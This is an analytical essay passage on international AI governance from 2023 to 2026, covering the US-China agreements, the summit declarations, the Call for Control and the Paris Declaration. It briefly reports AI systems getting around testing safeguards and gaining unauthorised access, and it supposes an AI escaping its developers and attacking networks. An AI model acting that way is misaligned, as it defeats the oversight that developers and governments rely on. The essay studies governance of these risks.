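The clearest agreement between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint document, but both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. This is the simplest kind of agreement on what to prevent. Neither government had to give up much to make it, since the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop",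 and there is no public sign that China planned to do otherwise.

Three months later, the Paris AI Action Summit produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". Its signatories, including China and India, wanted to narrow digital divides, protect jobs, limit AI's environmental costs and make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

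The two powers agreed on dangers in 2023 and on a prohibition in 2024, then split over a vision for AI in 2025. Those events alone would strongly support the case for prevention, but they are not the whole record.

The Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not fit this pattern. Its first signatories were 86 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and two international organisations. It took its theme from a Sanskrit phrase about the welfare and happiness of all. The signatories wanted wider access to computing and data, more AI for science, better training for workers and AI that was "secure, trustworthy and robust". They listed several initiatives, such as a charter on spreading AI and a shared collection of testing tools, and described them as voluntary.

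The Delhi summit is evidence against the claim that governments cannot agree on a vision for AI. Governments signed the Delhi text only because it required nothing of them, but nearly the same is true of Bletchley, where they acknowledged catastrophic risks without having to give anything up. Anyone who discounts Delhi for that reason has to discount Bletchley too, and then neither summit is much evidence about whether governments would accept a demanding ban more readily than a demanding common programme.

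### Two official visions

Governments can sign the same hopeful text while holding incompatible ideas about who should be in charge. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials link both proposals to a shared future for humanity with the United Nations at the centre, the same vision as in the World Internet Conference report. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

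The Trump administration has been just as consistent in opposing global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. He repeated this at the Delhi summit, whose declaration his government endorsed. The administration wants American companies to lead and allies to build on American chips and models. So each government favours an international order in which its own country would do well.

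In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop AI, and each government supported the other's. But governments disagree even about institutions with little power. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI that can assess evidence but cannot regulate anyone. The United States cast one of the two votes against.

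A common vision can become law among governments that already share it. The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty does not require parties to apply it to national security, and it gives them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, so it leaves out much of what a halt would have to cover. Still, the first binding treaty on AI is about values rather than a ban, which is some evidence against the view that prohibitions must come first.

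### The companies ask for a brake

In 2026 the discussion moved from who benefits from AI to whether anyone can control it. One early sign was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, in which AI company employees asked for a way to slow down later, a much smaller request than stopping now. A government could build inspection tools without deciding whether it would ever use them.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Guo responded two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he was more conciliatory and called for prompt measures to keep AI from getting out of control.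 The two answers are compatible, because China can take the danger seriously and still distrust a slowdown proposed by the heads of American companies, particularly one that would begin while those companies were ahead.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised a different objection on 16 September, warning that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His criticism is the stronger one because even if Amodei, Altman and Musk all meant what they said, none of them could check whether the others had slowed down, and other developers had promised nothing. Companies that agreed on a common pace among themselves might also break competition law.

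Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers part of that criticism by relying on legislation instead of goodwill. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement and is easy to reverse if it proves unnecessary.

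A country that adopted the 90-day wait alone would slow its own companies but not their foreign competitors. If American companies waited 90 days twice and Chinese companies did not wait at all, the delays would add up to about six months, roughly the lead Scher and colleagues guess the United States has. The actual loss would be smaller, because the companies could keep working in other ways during the wait. Even so, the rule would be much easier to defend in Washington if China had one too.

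Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The criticism has some merit, since a large company can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can. But the power to block training would first affect the companies training the most powerful models, including Anthropic. The law's thresholds would determine whether the plan mostly restrained the leading companies or mostly protected them.

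### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the American side also announced a regular dialogue.

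A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous mistake, even though it prohibits nothing. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked American networks, China could explain the attack before the United States treated it as an act of war. The precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But such channels only work if both sides use them. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

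The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could make a prohibition harder to draft. If two governments call all AI "superintelligence", a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on everything from medical software to chatbots, and negotiators would need another word for the systems they wanted to stop.

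Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in public Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to address its security risks together. After their private talks, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what those were. According to China's account, both countries would keep AI "always under human control".

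The most specific claim came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how such an agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

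This reported understanding covers far more than the one reached in Lima, since militaries use AI in many decisions that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It is also much less firm, because one government's finance minister described it in a 2026 interview, whereas both governments wrote down the same commitment in 2024. And a human could be "involved" without having much control. If an AI system proposes 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift and one officer approves each of them, the officer is involved in every decision but has only about 29 seconds for each.

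The Shenzhen talks fit the idea that rivals can agree more easily on what to avoid than on what to build. In the same week, Trump rejected global regulation and reportedly accepted human involvement in military decisions. The military agreement may have been easier because it was preventive, but it may also have been easier because it was bilateral, unwritten and impossible to check.

### The Call for Control

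Other governments have been more willing to put their positions in writing. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway, Finland and many other countries published a joint call, reproduced in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 signatories are Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and 21 national leaders or ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China.

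The signatories first point to AI systems that have already got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

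That last phrase comes close to MacAskill's proposed convention, except that the September signatories do not say anyone would have to pause. A company could keep training its model while ministers discussed whether it was safe. An institution that can only call a meeting would still be useful if it could call one early enough, but the signatories have not said where the thresholds would be.

Two days later the Security Council met to discuss AI. The Council is one of the few bodies that can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, much as either could block action under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. That month 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*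 (2026).

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The most detailed text so far came from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, so the lists were evidently still changing. Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

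The agreement opens with a common goal. The signatories want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and they commit to a framework for cooperation "to operationalize this shared vision". Nearly everything after that is about preventing harm, and some duties are worded much more strongly than others.

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This matters because a dangerous system might do damage before the company releases it. Their commitment to outside evaluation is weaker, because they will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which lets a company argue that what it already does is enough.

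The developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from published models. The shutdown duty doesn't apply to copies that other people have downloaded, because it covers only operations within the developer's control. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release models for download. The declaration is therefore least firm on publishing models, which is one of the most clearly irreversible steps in AI development.

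Governments promise to protect whistleblowers by giving them confidential ways to raise concerns. They "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All the signatories favour faster sharing of information about serious incidents, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let researchers compare models more easily.

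The declaration does not specify when a developer should use the shutdown mechanism, nor does it forbid training any particular kind of model. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which its signatories cite as groundwork. Companies in Seoul said they would hold back a model if they could not contain its risks, although each set its own risk limit. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped to launch the red-lines campaign, complained that the new declaration was too weak.

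Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", but the most important such authority for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI is the US government, which has not signed. A French regulator can set conditions for a model sold in France, but it cannot stop a training run at a data centre in Texas.

By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories to the declaration, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and he argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of access to markets. This could give the declaration more force, and the Montreal Protocol used trade in a similar way. Google and Meta would take such a condition seriously if large economies applied it together, but it would have less effect on a company that expected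 superintelligence to be worth more than all its foreign customers.

In the same week, dozens of countries joined a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI, judging by the web address of The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). This comparison is more useful than most because both texts had the same host, city and timing. The narrower text attracted more governments at first. This may be because governments agree more easily on a specific harm to prevent, but it may also be because they prefer promises that require little of them, and protecting children does not affect who is ahead in frontier AI.

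### A deadline from the United Nations

At the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework within a year. He also wanted independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with help for countries that cannot yet do these things themselves.

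The next day he told the Security Council that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), and again called for negotiations on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons. These are the only parts of his programme that would clearly forbid something.

The main problem for many governments is having no say. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion about AI before. Their priorities showed in Bridgetown, where participants called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South and proposed regional pools of chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted to make it a condition of sale.

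Mottley's idea is unusual because a small country could use it without permission from the United States or China. It would protect Barbados from a faulty product but not from a system that escaped from a laboratory in California, so small countries also need a say in what happens there. The interest in chips and investment suggests that a purely preventive treaty would disappoint much of the world. As with nuclear technology and CFCs, poorer countries will probably want something in return for restraint.

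Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. There is reason to doubt that they will. AI100, a Stanford University project, published a review on 10 November that found no progress in five years of international talks on AI safety. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), relaying the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, reports that in the reviewers' view the summit declarations have no legal force and have not affected norms. The reviewers thought effective rules would require cooperation between the United States and China, both of which treat AI as a contest they must win.

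On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing agreed with Amodei's latest position. He opposes a pause by American companies alone but thinks everyone should act if a pause could be global, verifiable and include China. The spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had noted the remarks and supported work at the United Nations towards a framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制* (2026).

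Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) presents Mao's answer as agreement with calls to keep AI safe and under control. That is fair, but she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Much of her answer repeated Guo's from September, including phrases about developing AI for good, preventing loss of control and practising "true multilateralism". Two meetings between the presidents had not visibly changed Beijing's public position. Her answer does not show that China would refuse a verifiable pause, because Amodei cannot offer one and a government has little reason to reveal its terms to a company executive before Washington has made a proposal.

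### How much this record can show

A crude count favors neither kind of agreement. Four of the texts that governments have endorsed since 2023 are mainly about harm or control: Bletchley, Lima, the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. The United States and China both joined two of these four. Two other texts, from Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, are mainly about a vision, and both powers joined one, which is also half. Counting the unwritten Shenzhen understanding raises the figure for prevention to three out of five, but the difference is far too small to support a conclusion.

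Changes of government explain part of the pattern. Biden's administration signed the declaration at Bletchley, and Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris three weeks after he took office. The American vote against the UN scientific panel, after the cooperative resolutions of 2024, also looks like a change of policy rather than a reaction to a particular kind of text. But a change of president cannot explain why Trump's administration refused one vision in 2025, endorsed another in 2026, and then declined to sign a declaration about safety.

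The Trump administration's choice of which AI agreements to accept seems to depend less on whether a text says what to pursue or what to prevent than on how vague it is and whether it might restrict American developers. The Delhi initiatives were voluntary and did not restrict American companies. The Paris Declaration would have committed the United States to oversee evaluations and strict safety standards at a time when it was resisting curbs on AI. Shenzhen also fits this pattern, since the promise made there about military decisions was unwritten and restricted no company.

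Britain's behaviour gives some support to the case for prevention, because it apparently responded to a text's attention to serious harms. It refused the 2025 statement partly because the text did not adequately address national security, and it signed the 2026 declaration, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But it also signed the Delhi declaration in between, so it did not require a focus on harm. AI was also much more powerful by November 2026, which might have led Britain to sign whatever the text contained.

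None of these agreements makes the United States or China give up a frontier system it wants to build. Governments have therefore not yet had to choose between a ban and a common programme when each would require them to give something up, and the argument for prevention depends on that choice. The agreement on nuclear launch decisions comes closest, but it formalised what one side had already promised. It also may not last, because Biden left office two months after making it and no treaty binds his successors to keep a human in control.
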